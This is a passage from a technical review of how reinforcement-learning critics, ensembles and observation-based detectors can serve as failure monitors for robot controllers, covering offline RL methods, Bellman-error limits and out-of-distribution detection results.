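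Some of the monitors already described avoid this problem. Du et al. and Gokmen et al. trained their critics on what happened in each recorded run, not on the critics' own predictions, so an error on one input could not spread in this way. Both critics could still be wrong on inputs their recordings did not cover.

### Why the maximum favours overestimates

If the critic had scored the jerk at −5 instead of 9, the error would have done no harm, because the maximum would have been 5, the correct value of the slow lift. Taking the maximum discards an underestimate of a bad action but passes a large overestimate back to earlier states.

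The effect grows with the number of actions. Suppose ten actions are equally good, and the critic's errors on them are independent and normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The critic is unbiased on each action, but the highest of the ten scores will exceed the true value by about 1.5 on average. With a hundred actions, the excess is about 2.5.

Fujimoto and colleagues note that this optimism can even be useful when a program learns by interaction, because it leads the program to explore.

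A monitor does not choose actions, but its critic may have trained the controller that does. If the critic overrates the jerk, training steers the controller towards it. The critic then gives a high score to the movement that drops the block, so the monitor raises no alarm. This risk is smaller when the controller learned by imitation and engineers trained the critic separately.

### How offline learning tried to repair its critics

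In an experiment reported in December 2018, Fujimoto and colleagues trained two copies of DDPG, a standard algorithm that trains a controller and a critic together, on a simulated one-legged robot called Hopper. Both copies learned at the same time from identical data, but one controlled the robot while the other learned only from the recordings. The second copy did much worse in every trial, and its value estimates diverged while those of the first remained stable.

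Better recordings did not solve the problem. The researchers tried a million steps collected with a lot of random movement, and the critic's values were still unstable. When they tried a million steps from an expert controller, the program soon began to choose actions the expert had not taken, because the critic overrated them.

Their remedy, batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ), uses a generative model to propose actions that resemble those recorded in similar states, and the critic chooses only among small variations of these. They proved that in a finite world without chance events, a simple version of BCQ does at least as well as the controller that made the recordings, starting from any state in the recordings.

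In June 2019, Kumar and colleagues reported a similar failure on a simulated running robot with expert recordings. The controller's returns were negative while the critic's values were enormous, and adding more recordings did not close the gap. They argued that BCQ was too restrictive, because if a nearly random controller made the recordings, a new controller that stays close to it will also behave almost randomly. Their method, BEAR, lets the new controller choose any action that is reasonably likely in the recordings.

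In October 2019, *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* tested standard and specialised methods on recordings from a single controller. Neither kind of method outperformed the controller that made the recordings.

The next major step changed the critic itself. In June 2020, Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, introduced a pessimistic critic, which is trained to err on the low side. Their method, CQL, adds a penalty to the usual squared Bellman error:

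α(E[Q(s,a) for the controller's actions] − E[Q(s,a) for the recorded actions]) + ½E[(Bellman error)²]

Minimising the first part lowers the values of actions that the controller favours and raises those of actions in the recordings. In the example above, it pushes the jerk's score down from 9 and the slow lift's score up from 5. The number α sets the strength of the penalty, and if it is large enough, the critic's average value for the controller's actions is, with high probability, no higher than the true value. CQL often achieved two to five times the return of earlier methods.

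Pessimistic values suit a monitor because a value that is too low causes a false alarm, while one that is too high can hide a failure. But the values are guaranteed to be pessimistic only for states in the recordings.

### Optimising actions against a fixed critic

More recent work shows that a critic can still mislead even when its training avoids bootstrapping from unseen actions. *Test-Time Gradient Guidance of Flow Policies in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhou, Peng and colleagues, 2026) used a frozen critic to improve the actions of robot controllers trained by imitation. Each controller starts with random numbers and refines them in ten steps into a sequence of five movements. At each step, the method adjusts the sequence in the direction that raises the critic's score.

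An earlier method, QFQL, calculates this direction at the half-finished sequence. The critic was trained only on finished sequences, so half-finished ones are outside its training data. The new method, QGF, first estimates the finished sequence and calculates the direction there.

Over twenty simulated tasks, QFQL produced sequences with higher critic scores than any other method tested, including drawing many sequences from the controller and picking the one the critic rated highest. Yet QFQL succeeded less often than QGF, as these averages over groups of five tasks show.

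| Tasks | Success with QFQL | Success with QGF |
|---|---|---|
| Three cubes | 50.3% | 70.1% |
| Four cubes | 3.9% | 6.9% |
| 4 × 4 puzzle | 33.9% | 47.6% |
| Scene | 86.9% | 87.0% |

QFQL's higher scores and lower success suggest that it was exploiting the critic's errors. Zhou and colleagues checked this by measuring how far each method's actions were from the nearest recorded action, and QFQL's were the farthest. QGF had a milder form of the same problem. Increasing the critic's influence usually improved success at first, but too much could reduce it by pushing the actions away from the recorded ones.

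The critic in the main experiments learned only from recorded actions, so the jerk in the earlier example could not have corrupted its targets. Its outputs for unfamiliar actions were still unreliable because nothing in its training had constrained them. But QGF used the same frozen critic and did better than earlier methods that optimise actions during use, so the critic was useful near its training data.

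More data may not be enough to repair a controller and critic trained offline. *SMAC* (de Lara and Shkurti, 2026) studied pairs that learn first from recordings and then by interaction, a switch that often makes their performance drop immediately. In two environments, the drop persisted even when the dataset was large enough to learn an optimal controller. This is weaker evidence against the critic, because the paper attributes the drop mainly to the path the weights take during further training. Its remedy is still relevant because the designer has to choose how the critic behaves where there are no data, in this case by making values fall as actions move away from the recorded ones.

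### Unfamiliar actions and unfamiliar observations

BCQ, BEAR and CQL deal with unfamiliar actions in familiar states, because every state used in offline training comes from the recordings. This includes the next state in each training target, so only the action in that next state can be new. Kumar and colleagues say this in the CQL paper and add that the controller may still meet unfamiliar states when it is tested.

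*Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a tutorial on the field, makes the same distinction. Unfamiliar actions distort the values during training, while unfamiliar states appear once the controller is in use, which is when a monitor operates. If dust covers the camera lens, the critic receives an image unlike any in its data, and CQL's guarantee does not apply even if the controller picks an ordinary action.

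A controller can also reach unfamiliar states by performing better than the behavior in its training data. *Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning via Balanced Replay and Pessimistic Q-Ensemble* (2021) gives the example of a simulated robot that learned to run by training on recordings of random movements. Once it runs, it enters states that are rare or absent in those recordings, and its Q-values there can be very inaccurate. A low value in such a state might mean only that the robot now moves better than it did in the recordings.

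Some researchers have tried to extend pessimism to states. *Dealing with the Unknown* (2021) observed that few methods dealt explicitly with unfamiliar states during training, and proposed one that keeps the value function low in those states. This requires first identifying which states are unfamiliar.

This solution would remove much of the advantage of using a critic as a monitor. If every unfamiliar observation received a low value, the critic would behave like a novelty detector, and the red tablecloth would set off the alarm even though the arm could still lift the block. A weaker penalty might avoid this false alarm, but it might also leave a dangerous new situation with a high value. Pessimism alone cannot separate the two cases because it depends on how unusual the observation is, not on what will happen next.

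Recent offline methods also avoid relying on values in unfamiliar states. *Beyond Penalization* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes value estimates for such states as "inherently unreliable". Its method predicts the state that an unfamiliar action would lead to, then checks that state with a separate model, which adds noise to it and tries to reconstruct the original. If the reconstruction error is above a threshold set on the training data, the method treats the action as harmful without consulting the critic. It compares values only when the predicted state is familiar.

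### Why values depend on details that actions do not

Even a critic that never bootstraps from an unseen action can fail on new observations, because predicting a value often takes more information than choosing an action. Raileanu and Fergus (2021) call this the policy-value representation asymmetry in *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*.

Two levels of Ninja, a platform game with computer-generated levels, illustrate the problem. In both, the character starts in the same kind of position and moving right is the correct action. A trained program takes 24 steps to finish the first level and 50 to finish the second. The reward is 10 at the goal and 0 before it, so with a discount of 0.99, the starting values would be about 7.9 and 6.1.

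The opening image shows the background, which is black in the short level and blue in the long one, but not the level's length. A critic can therefore reduce its training error by associating black with a high value and blue with a low one. This works on the training levels, but the colour has no effect on the length of a new level. The controller does not need the colour, since the correct action is the same in both levels.

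Raileanu and Fergus tested the idea by training programs on 200, 500, 1,000, 2,000, 5,000 and 10,000 levels of each game. Programs trained on more levels scored better on unseen levels, but their critics had larger errors at the end of training.

They also followed the critic's output through a single Ninja level. For a program trained on 200 levels, the output rose almost in a straight line as the number of steps left fell. A single image does not contain that number, so they concluded that the critic had memorised features of the level. The output did not follow the same straight line for a program trained on 10,000 levels.

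The experiment is limited evidence about monitors. The controller and critic shared one network, and the researchers mainly tested whether fitting the values harmed the controller. They did not measure how well the critics could predict failures on unseen levels. Training error could also be larger simply because 10,000 levels are harder to fit than 200.

Their solution helps the controller more than it would help a monitor. They gave the controller and the critic separate networks, and trained the controller's network to predict advantages, which depend less on the length of the level. In a further version, they also trained another network to identify which of two observations came first in an episode, and adjusted the controller's features until it could not. This version averaged 163.7 on unseen levels across sixteen games, on a scale where the standard algorithm scores 100. But the separate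 critic still showed the straight-line pattern, so it had presumably memorised the levels too. The further version also removes information from the controller's features about how far the episode has progressed, which a progress monitor needs.

This weakens the argument that a critic will ignore a harmless change such as the red tablecloth. The critic will ignore it only if the tablecloth did not help predict returns in training. If the recordings from one kitchen were slow and those from another were fast, a critic could learn to associate wall colour with the time remaining.

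The problem should be smaller when the observation shows how much of the task is left. A camera above a table can show how far the block is from its target, whereas the start of a Ninja level does not show the goal. This may partly explain why Bhardwaj and colleagues' progress monitor worked almost as well on new tasks as on its training tasks.

### Small Bellman errors and large value errors

While the robot is working, a monitor can compare each of the critic's predictions with the next, but not with the true value, because the outcome is still unknown. In *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?*, Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues (2022) studied how much comparing successive predictions reveals about the critic's accuracy.

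Let Δ be the value error, meaning the critic's prediction minus the true value. The Bellman error, measured here as the prediction minus its target, is then

Δ(s,a) − γE[Δ(s′,a′)]

If both predictions are too high, the errors largely cancel. With a discount of 0.99, a critic that overestimates every value by 1 has a Bellman error of only 0.01. If its predictions are instead randomly 1 too high or 1 too low, they are just as far from the truth, but the average size of the Bellman error is 1. At this discount, an average Bellman error of 1 can correspond to an average value error anywhere from about 0.5 to 100.

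When the data are incomplete, a critic can have zero Bellman error on them and still assign the wrong values. In a world with two states and no rewards, every value should be 0. Suppose the recordings contain only the step from the first state to the second, and the discount is 0.9. A critic that gives the first state a value of 9 and the second a value of 10 has a Bellman error of zero on those recordings, since 0.9 × 10 = 9. Multiplying both values by a thousand would leave the error at zero.

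Fujimoto and colleagues found the same mismatch in simulated robots. They trained critics in two ways, by minimising the Bellman error directly and by fitted Q-evaluation, which repeatedly trains the critic towards targets from an earlier copy of itself. The recordings came from an expert controller with varying amounts of random noise. These are the results for HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, with the Bellman error given as a mean square and the value error as a fraction of the average true value.

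| Noise in the recordings | Direct method: Bellman error | Direct method: value error | Fitted Q-evaluation: Bellman error | Fitted Q-evaluation: value error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.96 | 0.03 | 38.96 | 0.03 |
| 0.1 | 2.02 | 0.36 | 1,375.71 | 0.13 |
| 0.3 | 0.34 | 0.49 | 1,219.08 | 0.18 |
| 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.50 | 144.04 | 0.25 |

With noise of 0.5, the direct method's Bellman error was about 1,600 times smaller than fitted Q-evaluation's, but its value error was twice as large. As the noise increased from 0.1 to 0.5, the direct method's Bellman error fell while its value error rose.

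The result counts most against comparing different critics by their Bellman errors. The researchers found that the two kinds of error were strongly correlated among critics trained by the same method and tested on data from the controller itself. An alarm that uses a single critic under familiar conditions is closer to this case. The correlation is no reassurance under unfamiliar conditions, because the critic's own errors can then change from one step to the next.

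The effect on an alarm is easier to see if the temporal-difference error, with the sign used earlier, is split into two parts. Writing Vπ for the true value under the controller,

δₜ = [Rₜ₊₁ + γVπ(Sₜ₊₁) − Vπ(Sₜ)] + [γΔ(Sₜ₊₁) − Δ(Sₜ)]

The first bracket measures a real change in the robot's prospects, and the second measures a change in the critic's error. The alarm receives only their sum, as these invented cases illustrate with a discount of 0.99 and no reward.

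| Event | True value | Critic's output | Temporal-difference error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block slips, critic is accurate | 0.80 to 0.30 | 0.80 to 0.30 | −0.50 |
| Block slips, critic overrates the new image | 0.80 to 0.30 | 0.80 to 0.80 | −0.01 |
| Someone adds a tablecloth, critic underrates the new image | 0.80 to 0.80 | 0.80 to 0.40 | −0.40 |
| One step later, tablecloth still there | 0.80 to 0.80 | 0.40 to 0.40 | 0.00 |

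In the second case the alarm misses a failure, and in the third it goes off for a harmless change. In the fourth, the critic's value is still wrong by 0.40, but the temporal-difference error is back to zero because the mistake is the same at both steps.

Comparing predictions a second apart, as in Bellman-Guided Retrials, solves part of this problem. A grip that loosens gradually may reduce the value by only 0.02 per step, which is easy to miss among ordinary fluctuations, but the fall adds up to 0.40 over twenty steps. An overestimate in the current prediction can still hide the failure. Researchers have to measure how often this happens on real robots, because the mathematics does not determine it.

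## The case for measuring how unsure the critic is

A critic's output for an unfamiliar observation depends partly on its random starting weights. Engineers can therefore find out when the value is unreliable by training several critics on the same task from different random starts and comparing their outputs. The critics should agree where the training data determine the answer, but their outputs tend to spread out elsewhere. The monitor raises an alarm when the spread is large, even if the predicted values are high.

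### Two kinds of uncertainty

Suppose a worn gripper holds the block in half of all attempts. Even a critic trained on a million attempts cannot predict whether the next one will succeed. Researchers call this aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness that more data of the same kind cannot remove. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data, so more data can reduce it.

In *Uncertainty-Based Out-of-Distribution Classification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Sedlmeier, Gabor and colleagues (2020) give the example of predicting how far cars travel in a fixed time. If nobody records the cars' speeds, the distances vary for no visible reason, no matter how many cars are observed. If the records include speed but every car so far has driven at the same speed, the uncertainty about faster cars is epistemic.

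The difference can be written as an equation. Let Y be 1 if the grip holds and 0 if it slips, and let p be the grip's unknown success rate. Then

Var(Y) = E[p(1 − p)] + Var(p)

The first term on the right is the uncertainty due to chance, and the second is the uncertainty due to not knowing p. Suppose all success rates seemed equally likely at the start. After five successes in ten attempts, the terms are about 0.231 and 0.019. After 500 successes in 1,000 attempts, they are about 0.2498 and 0.0002. The next attempt is as unpredictable as before, but almost none of the uncertainty now comes from a lack of data.

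Only Var(p) helps to identify unfamiliar observations. The worn gripper may be risky, but a critic trained on a thousand examples of it can estimate its success rate well. Sedlmeier and colleagues build their method on an earlier finding that epistemic uncertainty is roughly inversely proportional to the density of the training data. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, warn against confusing the two kinds of uncertainty. Some critics predict the whole range of possible returns instead of the average, but this range describes chance, and the training data do not constrain it for an unfamiliar image either.

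### Disagreement between critics

A group of critics trained in this way is an ensemble. With K critics whose average output is V̄(s), the usual measure of disagreement is the variance:

u(s) = (1/K) Σₖ (Vₖ(s) − V̄(s))²

The standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance, is in the same units as the value. Here are five hypothetical critics that predict the chance of a successful lift.

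| Situation | Five outputs | Average | Standard deviation | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, good grip | 0.78, 0.80, 0.81, 0.79, 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.014 | 0.80 |
| Familiar, worn gripper | 0.48, 0.50, 0.51, 0.49, 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.014 | 0.50 |
| Familiar, block dropped | 0.08, 0.10, 0.11, 0.09, 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.014 | 0.10 |
| Unfamiliar, critics disagree | 0.95, 0.70, 0.40, 0.85, 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.19 | 0.10 |
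| Unfamiliar, critics agree | 0.78, 0.80, 0.81, 0.79, 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.014 | 0.10 |

In the fourth row, the outputs differ from their average by 0.25, 0, −0.30, 0.15 and −0.10. The squares add up to 0.185, so the variance is 0.037 and the standard deviation is about 0.19. An alarm that goes off when the standard deviation exceeds 0.05 would catch this failure, even though the average is high enough to hide it.

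The same threshold misses the dropped block, because the critics' scores for it are close together and correctly low. A monitor can cover both cases by subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation from the average score. Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum (2022), in *Why So Pessimistic?*, train controllers on a score of this kind. With a multiple of two, the five rows score 0.77, 0.47, 0.07, 0.32 and 0.77, so an alarm below 0.40 catches the third and fourth rows. Nothing computed from the critics' outputs can catch the last row, because its outputs are identical to those for a good grip.

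Disagreement between critics can also give an early warning. Suppose a familiar state leads to one that the data barely cover, and the critics disagree about the second state by 0.19. If each critic trains on its own prediction for the second state, most of that disagreement passes back to the first. *Universal Value-Function Uncertainties* (Zanger, Weltevrede and Oren, 2025) describes such disagreement as reflecting uncertainty that the controller may meet later. A monitor that checks only whether the current image is unusual would miss that later uncertainty.

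### Dropout and random priors

Training and running five or ten separate networks takes a lot of computation. An ensemble needs less if its critics share most of their layers and each has its own output, called a head. To keep the heads different, engineers can train each one on a random part of the data, a technique called bootstrapping.

Dropout needs only one network. During training, it switches off randomly chosen neurons at each step, which helps prevent overfitting. If the monitor keeps dropout on after training, it can run the same observation through the network many times and measure the variance of the outputs.

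Osband and colleagues proved that the variance of a dropout network's outputs is a poor measure of how much data the network has seen. If an engineer copies every training example a thousand times, the best dropout network has the same spread of outputs as before. Newer versions learn how many neurons to switch off, which helps with enough data, but they point out that there is no guarantee of how quickly it does.

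Ordinary ensembles have a different weakness. If a program has never received a reward, all its critics may learn to output zero everywhere, including in states they have never seen. They then agree without any evidence. Osband and colleagues addressed this by adding a random prior function to each critic:

Qₖ(s,a) = fₖ(s,a) + βpₖ(s,a)

Here pₖ is a network with random weights that never change, and β sets its influence. Training adjusts only fₖ so that the sum fits the data. Suppose the correct value in a familiar state is 0.8 and two critics' priors contribute 0.3 and −0.2. The trained parts must then supply 0.5 and 1.0. If the priors change to −0.1 and 0.4 on an unfamiliar image while the trained parts stay the same, the critics output 0.4 and 1.4.

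Osband and colleagues proved that, for linear models with normally distributed noise, the method draws exact samples from the Bayesian posterior. There is no such proof for deep networks, where the trained part may cancel the prior on inputs outside the training data.

### Tests in altered games

*Uncertainty-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Sedlmeier, Gabor and colleagues, 2019) compared these methods in a small grid world divided by a wall. During training, the program started in the left half and had to reach a goal in the right half. The researchers then swapped the halves and measured how uncertain the critic was about the actions it chose.

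Ensembles with ten heads produced more uncertainty in the swapped world than in the familiar one throughout 10,000 training episodes, and random priors widened the gap. Two versions of dropout were unreliable. They sometimes showed this difference early in training, but it later reversed.

The 2020 study changed the environments gradually, moving the start and goal closer together in the grid world and moving the landing pad in a lunar-lander game. The detector flagged any observation whose uncertainty was more than one standard deviation above the training average. This threshold is sensitive, since it would flag about 16% of familiar observations if their uncertainties were normally distributed.

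In the grid world, the ensembles' F1 scores ranged from 0.674 for the smallest change to 0.958 for a much larger one. Their best score in the lunar lander was 0.903. Dropout scored between 0.020 and 0.738 in the grid world and between 0.280 and 0.484 in the lunar lander, with no clear relation to the size of the change.

The score of 0.674 is weaker than it looks, because a detector that flagged every observation as unfamiliar would score 0.667 if familiar and unfamiliar observations were equally common. But the test was partly unfair to the detector. It counted every observation from an altered environment as unfamiliar, even though, with the smallest change, 64% of the possible combinations of start and goal columns had also occurred in training.

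The researchers also found that the ensembles' uncertainty rose as the controller's return fell. With dropout, uncertainty fell sharply between two grid-world settings even though the return also fell. The ensemble result is encouraging for a failure monitor, but it is based on averages across environments, not individual attempts. The study also focused on environments without random events, so it did not test whether the method can separate uncertainty due to unfamiliarity from uncertainty due to chance.

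### Disagreement as a switch in video streaming

Rotman and colleagues tested whether disagreement could signal when a system should stop using its learned controller. The controller, Pensieve, chooses the picture quality for each four-second piece of a streamed video. Its reward rises with quality and falls with pauses and with changes in quality. When the monitor raises an alarm, the system switches to a simple rule called Buffer-Based.

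The researchers compared three signals:

- A novelty detector checked whether recent network speeds resembled those in the training data.
- Five controllers, trained from different random starts, each gave probabilities for the available qualities, and the monitor measured how much these differed.
- Five value networks, all trained to predict the returns of the same controller, each gave a value, and the monitor measured how much these differed.

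For both ensembles, the monitor discarded the two outputs furthest from the average. For the value networks, it then added up the other three outputs' distances from their own average. In the fourth row of the earlier table, the discarded outputs are 0.40 and 0.95. The remaining outputs average about 0.72, and their distances from that average add up to 0.27. The same calculation for the familiar good grip gives 0.02.

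The alarm went off when the variance of this sum over the last five steps stayed above a threshold for a set number of consecutive steps. Taken literally, this rule detects disagreement that fluctuates, so critics that disagreed by a large but constant amount would not trigger it.

The data came from a 3G mobile network in Norway, a 4G network in Belgium and four artificial sources of network speeds. Rotman and colleagues trained Pensieve on each of the six datasets and tested it on all six, which gave six matched pairs and 30 mismatched ones. To make the comparison fair, they set the two ensembles' thresholds so that both performed as well as the novelty detector on each training distribution. All three monitored systems therefore did equally well in matched conditions. They did better than Buffer-Based, but they did worse than Pensieve alone because they sometimes switched unnecessarily.

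In mismatched conditions, Pensieve alone usually did worse than Buffer-Based and sometimes worse than choosing qualities at random. All three monitors improved its minimum, average and median scores over the 30 pairs. Disagreement among value networks gave the highest maximum, while novelty detection gave the highest minimum and average. The two had similar medians.

Disagreement among controllers did worst overall. Its median was slightly higher than the others', but its minimum was much lower and its average was below that of random choices. Rotman and colleagues suggest that the five controllers had learned different but equally good strategies, so they disagreed even on the training data. Matching the threshold to performance on those data then set it too high for the monitor to detect real problems. The value networks avoided this because they all estimated the value of the same controller.

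Eilers, Burton and colleagues (2023) describe the same difficulty in *Safety Assurance with Ensemble-based Uncertainty Estimation and overlapping alternative Predictions*. If a robot can pass an obstacle on either side, well-trained controllers may choose different sides. To correct for this, they subtract the disagreement found in the most similar familiar situation, so that only the excess counts as a warning.

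Rotman and colleagues attribute the contrast between value networks and novelty detection to how cautious each method is. The novelty detector switches whenever conditions look unfamiliar, which limits the damage. The value networks may agree in unfamiliar conditions, in which case Pensieve stays in control and can perform better than Buffer-Based would. A critic-based monitor is supposed to have this advantage, but it came with a lower minimum and average.

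The experiment covers one application and measures stream quality, not how many bad decisions each monitor caught. The novelty detector took less than eight seconds to train, while each value network took about four hours. Each decision took 0.5 milliseconds with the novelty detector and 4 milliseconds with the value networks, a difference that hardly matters for a choice made every few seconds.

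### Whether disagreement tracks the critic's error

A high disagreement score is useful only if the critics are wrong. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Posterior-Averaged Bellman Flow Matching for Distributional Critics*, checked this with pairs of critics on a simulated puzzle task. They took 128 state-action pairs held out of training and mixed each recorded action with a random one, in six steps from entirely recorded to entirely random. To estimate the correct value, they forced the robot to take the mixed action, let the controller continue, and averaged the returns of 64 runs.

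These critics predict a range of returns by turning random numbers into possible outcomes. Li and colleagues measured disagreement as the difference between the two critics' outputs, and gave both critics the same random numbers so that chance in the sampling would not look like disagreement. They then averaged the disagreement and the prediction error over all 128 pairs and eight training runs.

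Across the six levels, the rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.943, which means that ranking the levels by disagreement gave the same order as ranking them by error, except for one swap between neighbouring levels. Average error therefore tended to be higher where the critics disagreed more, but this result rests on six averages from one task. It does not show how well disagreement would identify a single bad prediction, which an alarm has to do.

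The experiment also changed only the actions. The states came from held-out recordings, so the critics never judged images with dust on the lens or physics that had changed since training. A camera fault could affect both critics in the same way, and this test would not reveal it.

### When critics agree and are wrong

Critics trained from different random starts are not independent, because they still share their data and usually their architecture, so they can learn the same mistake. For example, five critics trained on the Ninja levels that Raileanu and Fergus describe could all link a black background with a high value. They would then agree on too high a value for a long level with a black background.

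Agreement may even increase as observations become stranger. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023) reports that, as inputs move away from the training data, a network's predictions often approach a constant, which tends to be close to the best guess the network could make without seeing the input. For a critic trained with squared error, that guess is the average return in the training data. If most training attempts succeeded, five critics could all approach the same high value. The finding does not show how often this happens to critics.

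Training critics on predictions can also make their disagreement misleading. Many methods train every critic in an ensemble towards one shared target, often the average prediction minus a penalty for disagreement. Ghasemipour and colleagues proved that, in very wide networks, this can turn the intended penalty into a bonus. They simulated 1,000 small problems with linear critics and excluded those in which the calculation could diverge. In 221 of the simulations, the estimate meant to be cautious was too optimistic.

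Their remedy is to use separate networks and train each one on its own predictions. This produced much better controllers on difficult maze tasks, and ensembles that shared parts to save computation did not perform as well. The experiments tested only controllers, so they don't show whether the method also makes a better alarm. Shared layers were good enough for the small games that Sedlmeier and colleagues used, but may not be for harder tasks.

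A single network may be able to estimate uncertainty with less computation than several separate ones. Zanger and colleagues train one network to match a fixed random network and use the remaining error as the measure of uncertainty. They prove that, for infinitely wide networks, this error equals the variance of an ensemble of independent value functions. However, a network that matched an ensemble perfectly would also miss the errors that the ensemble misses.

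Random priors do not always prevent false agreement either. *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* (Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues, 2026) trained networks on separate clusters of points along a line. Both an ordinary ensemble of ten and one with standard random priors became confident in the gaps between clusters. A critic trained on very light and very heavy blocks might become confident about medium ones in the same way, without having seen any. Replacing the standard priors with sums of random waves kept uncertainty high in the gaps. The wavelength controls how quickly uncertainty returns away from the data.

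They also found that priors can interfere with a critic's training. Because the prior appears in both the prediction and its target, the trained part behaves as if the reward were

r + γp(s′,a′) − p(s,a)

The last two terms have nothing to do with the task, so they add noise that spreads through the critic's predictions. Diaz-Bone and colleagues used separate networks to learn the reward, cancel the prior on familiar inputs and pass the remaining uncertainty back in time. On a task where a cart swings up a pole, the resulting uncertainty estimates were better at identifying states the controller rarely visited and tracked the error in the value more closely. They designed the method to help programs explore, so we don't yet know how well it would work as an alarm on a robot.

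Even a score based on a random network can fail to detect a small change in the observations. In *A Decision Metric for the Use of a Deep Reinforcement Learning Policy*, Selby and Staley (2022) trained one network to copy the output of another, whose weights were random and fixed, while a controller learned the video game Breakout. Afterwards, a large gap between the two networks' outputs was meant to indicate an unfamiliar image. When the background changed from black to dark grey, the copy was still so accurate that the scores overlapped with those for normal images. Passing the random network's output through a rapidly varying sine function separated the two sets of scores better. But Selby and Staley chose the sine's frequency by looking at the same altered backgrounds, and they acknowledge that engineers cannot predict every change in advance.

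Another solution is to train an ensemble of critics to disagree. Danesh, Wabartha and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation*, added training examples from simulations with altered physics. Each critic learns to satisfy the Bellman equation on normal examples, but its training loss falls when it violates the equation on altered ones. This encourages the critics' estimates to diverge.

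They tested this by changing the mass of Ant, a simulated four-legged robot. Two existing ensemble methods, PBRL and RORL, failed to separate familiar masses from unfamiliar ones. Two others, EDAC and DARL, separated them only at some stages of training, even though EDAC's training encourages its critics to differ. The new method separated them consistently. These results support both the objection to ordinary ensembles and the proposed remedy.

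Danesh and colleagues then used the method to decide whether a controller was ready for a real ANYmal-D, a four-legged robot. They recorded ten runs of a safe controller on the robot and measured how much the new controller's critics disagreed about those recordings. Disagreement exceeded the threshold after training that varied the robot's mass by up to 1 kg in either direction. Widening the range to 3 kg and training further brought it below the threshold. The robot then completed every 60-second trial on concrete, carpet and coated stone, including trials with a 3 kg load. These trials don't show whether the rejected controller would have failed.

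Danesh and colleagues also prove that the correct Q-values change when the physics changes. Frozen critics will not necessarily disagree when this happens, because their weights contain no information about the new physics beyond what the training examples supplied. For example, critics that have learned to disagree about heavier robots may still agree when the camera is dirty. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) similarly treats disagreement among models that predict the next state as a proxy for missing data, not as a complete anomaly score.

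## The case for watching observations and transitions instead of the critic

A critic turns everything the robot observes into one number, and very different situations can get the same number. A block halfway to its target in a strong gripper and a block almost there in a weak one might both have a value of 0.80. If the gripper weakens during the lift, even a perfectly accurate critic may output 0.80 both before and after.

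A small change Δs in the state changes the value by about

ΔV ≈ ∇V(s) · Δs

where ∇V(s) lists how strongly the value responds to each number in the state. The state of HalfCheetah, the simulated running robot, usually has 17 numbers. Small changes in 16 independent directions therefore leave its value almost the same. Training several critics does not fully solve the problem, because a fault can leave the robot in familiar states, where the critics agree.

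Some researchers therefore leave the critic out and measure unfamiliarity from the observations or the transitions between them. Their detectors learn from recordings of normal operation, without rewards or examples of failure. Many also work with any controller, including one that never had a critic.

### Distance from familiar observations

The simplest detector measures how far a new observation is from the recorded ones. Ordinary distance works badly because some measurements vary more than others, and many rise and fall together. The Mahalanobis distance corrects for both. Suppose two measurements each have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.9. The observations (2, 2) and (2, −2) are at the same ordinary distance from the mean, but their squared Mahalanobis distances are about 4.2 and 80. The second is much larger because the recordings contain many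 cases where both measurements are high and almost none where one is high and the other low.

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Anomaly Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, applied this distance to controllers for Atari games. Instead of raw pixels, they used the features f(s) that the controller's network computes in its last layer before the output, compressed to 50 numbers. For each action c, they collected the features of states in which the controller chose that action, and calculated their mean μ_c and covariance matrix Σ_c, which describes how the features vary together. The anomaly score is the squared distance to the nearest of these clusters:

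M(s) = min_c (f(s) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ_c⁻¹ (f(s) − μ_c)

If the features in each cluster follow a normal distribution, the squared distance to the correct cluster follows a chi-squared distribution, so the threshold comes from a standard table. For 50 features, 5% of normal states would exceed a threshold of about 67.5. Since the score uses the nearest cluster, the false-alarm rate should be 5% or lower.

A few odd recordings can stretch a cluster so much that real anomalies fall inside it. Zhang and colleagues therefore also tested a robust version, which fits the cluster to the most tightly packed subset of the recordings.

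The tests covered both versions on six games and used three kinds of bad state: images with random noise, images from a different game, and adversarial images, which contain tiny changes calculated to push the controller towards its least likely action. Half of the test states were bad, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Game | Bad states | Accuracy, ordinary version | Accuracy, robust version |
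|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | Random noise (standard deviation 0.04) | 63.3% | 88.5% |
| Breakout | Adversarial changes (size 0.01) | 95.3% | 92.6% |
| Breakout | Images from Asterix | 50.4% | 90.6% |
| Fishing Derby | Images from Enduro | 50.0% | 94.5% |
| Fishing Derby | Images from Tutankham | 50.4% | 62.0% |
| Asterix | Images from Space Invaders | 49.4% | 46.4% |

The ordinary version's accuracy on images from another game varied widely. It reached 99.1% on Enduro images in Tutankham but was close to guessing in 8 of the 12 cross-game tests, even though any person would notice such images at once. This is probably because its features come from a network trained only to choose actions in its own game, and such a network can turn an image from another game into ordinary features. The objection that critics discard evidence of change therefore applies to this detector too.

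The robust version's extra sensitivity may also cause more false alarms. In the racing game Enduro, it scored 95.9% on every strong disturbance because it caught every bad state but flagged about 8% of normal ones. The ordinary version scored 99.4% on adversarial images in the same game, so its false-alarm rate was at most 1.2%.

### A motor at half strength

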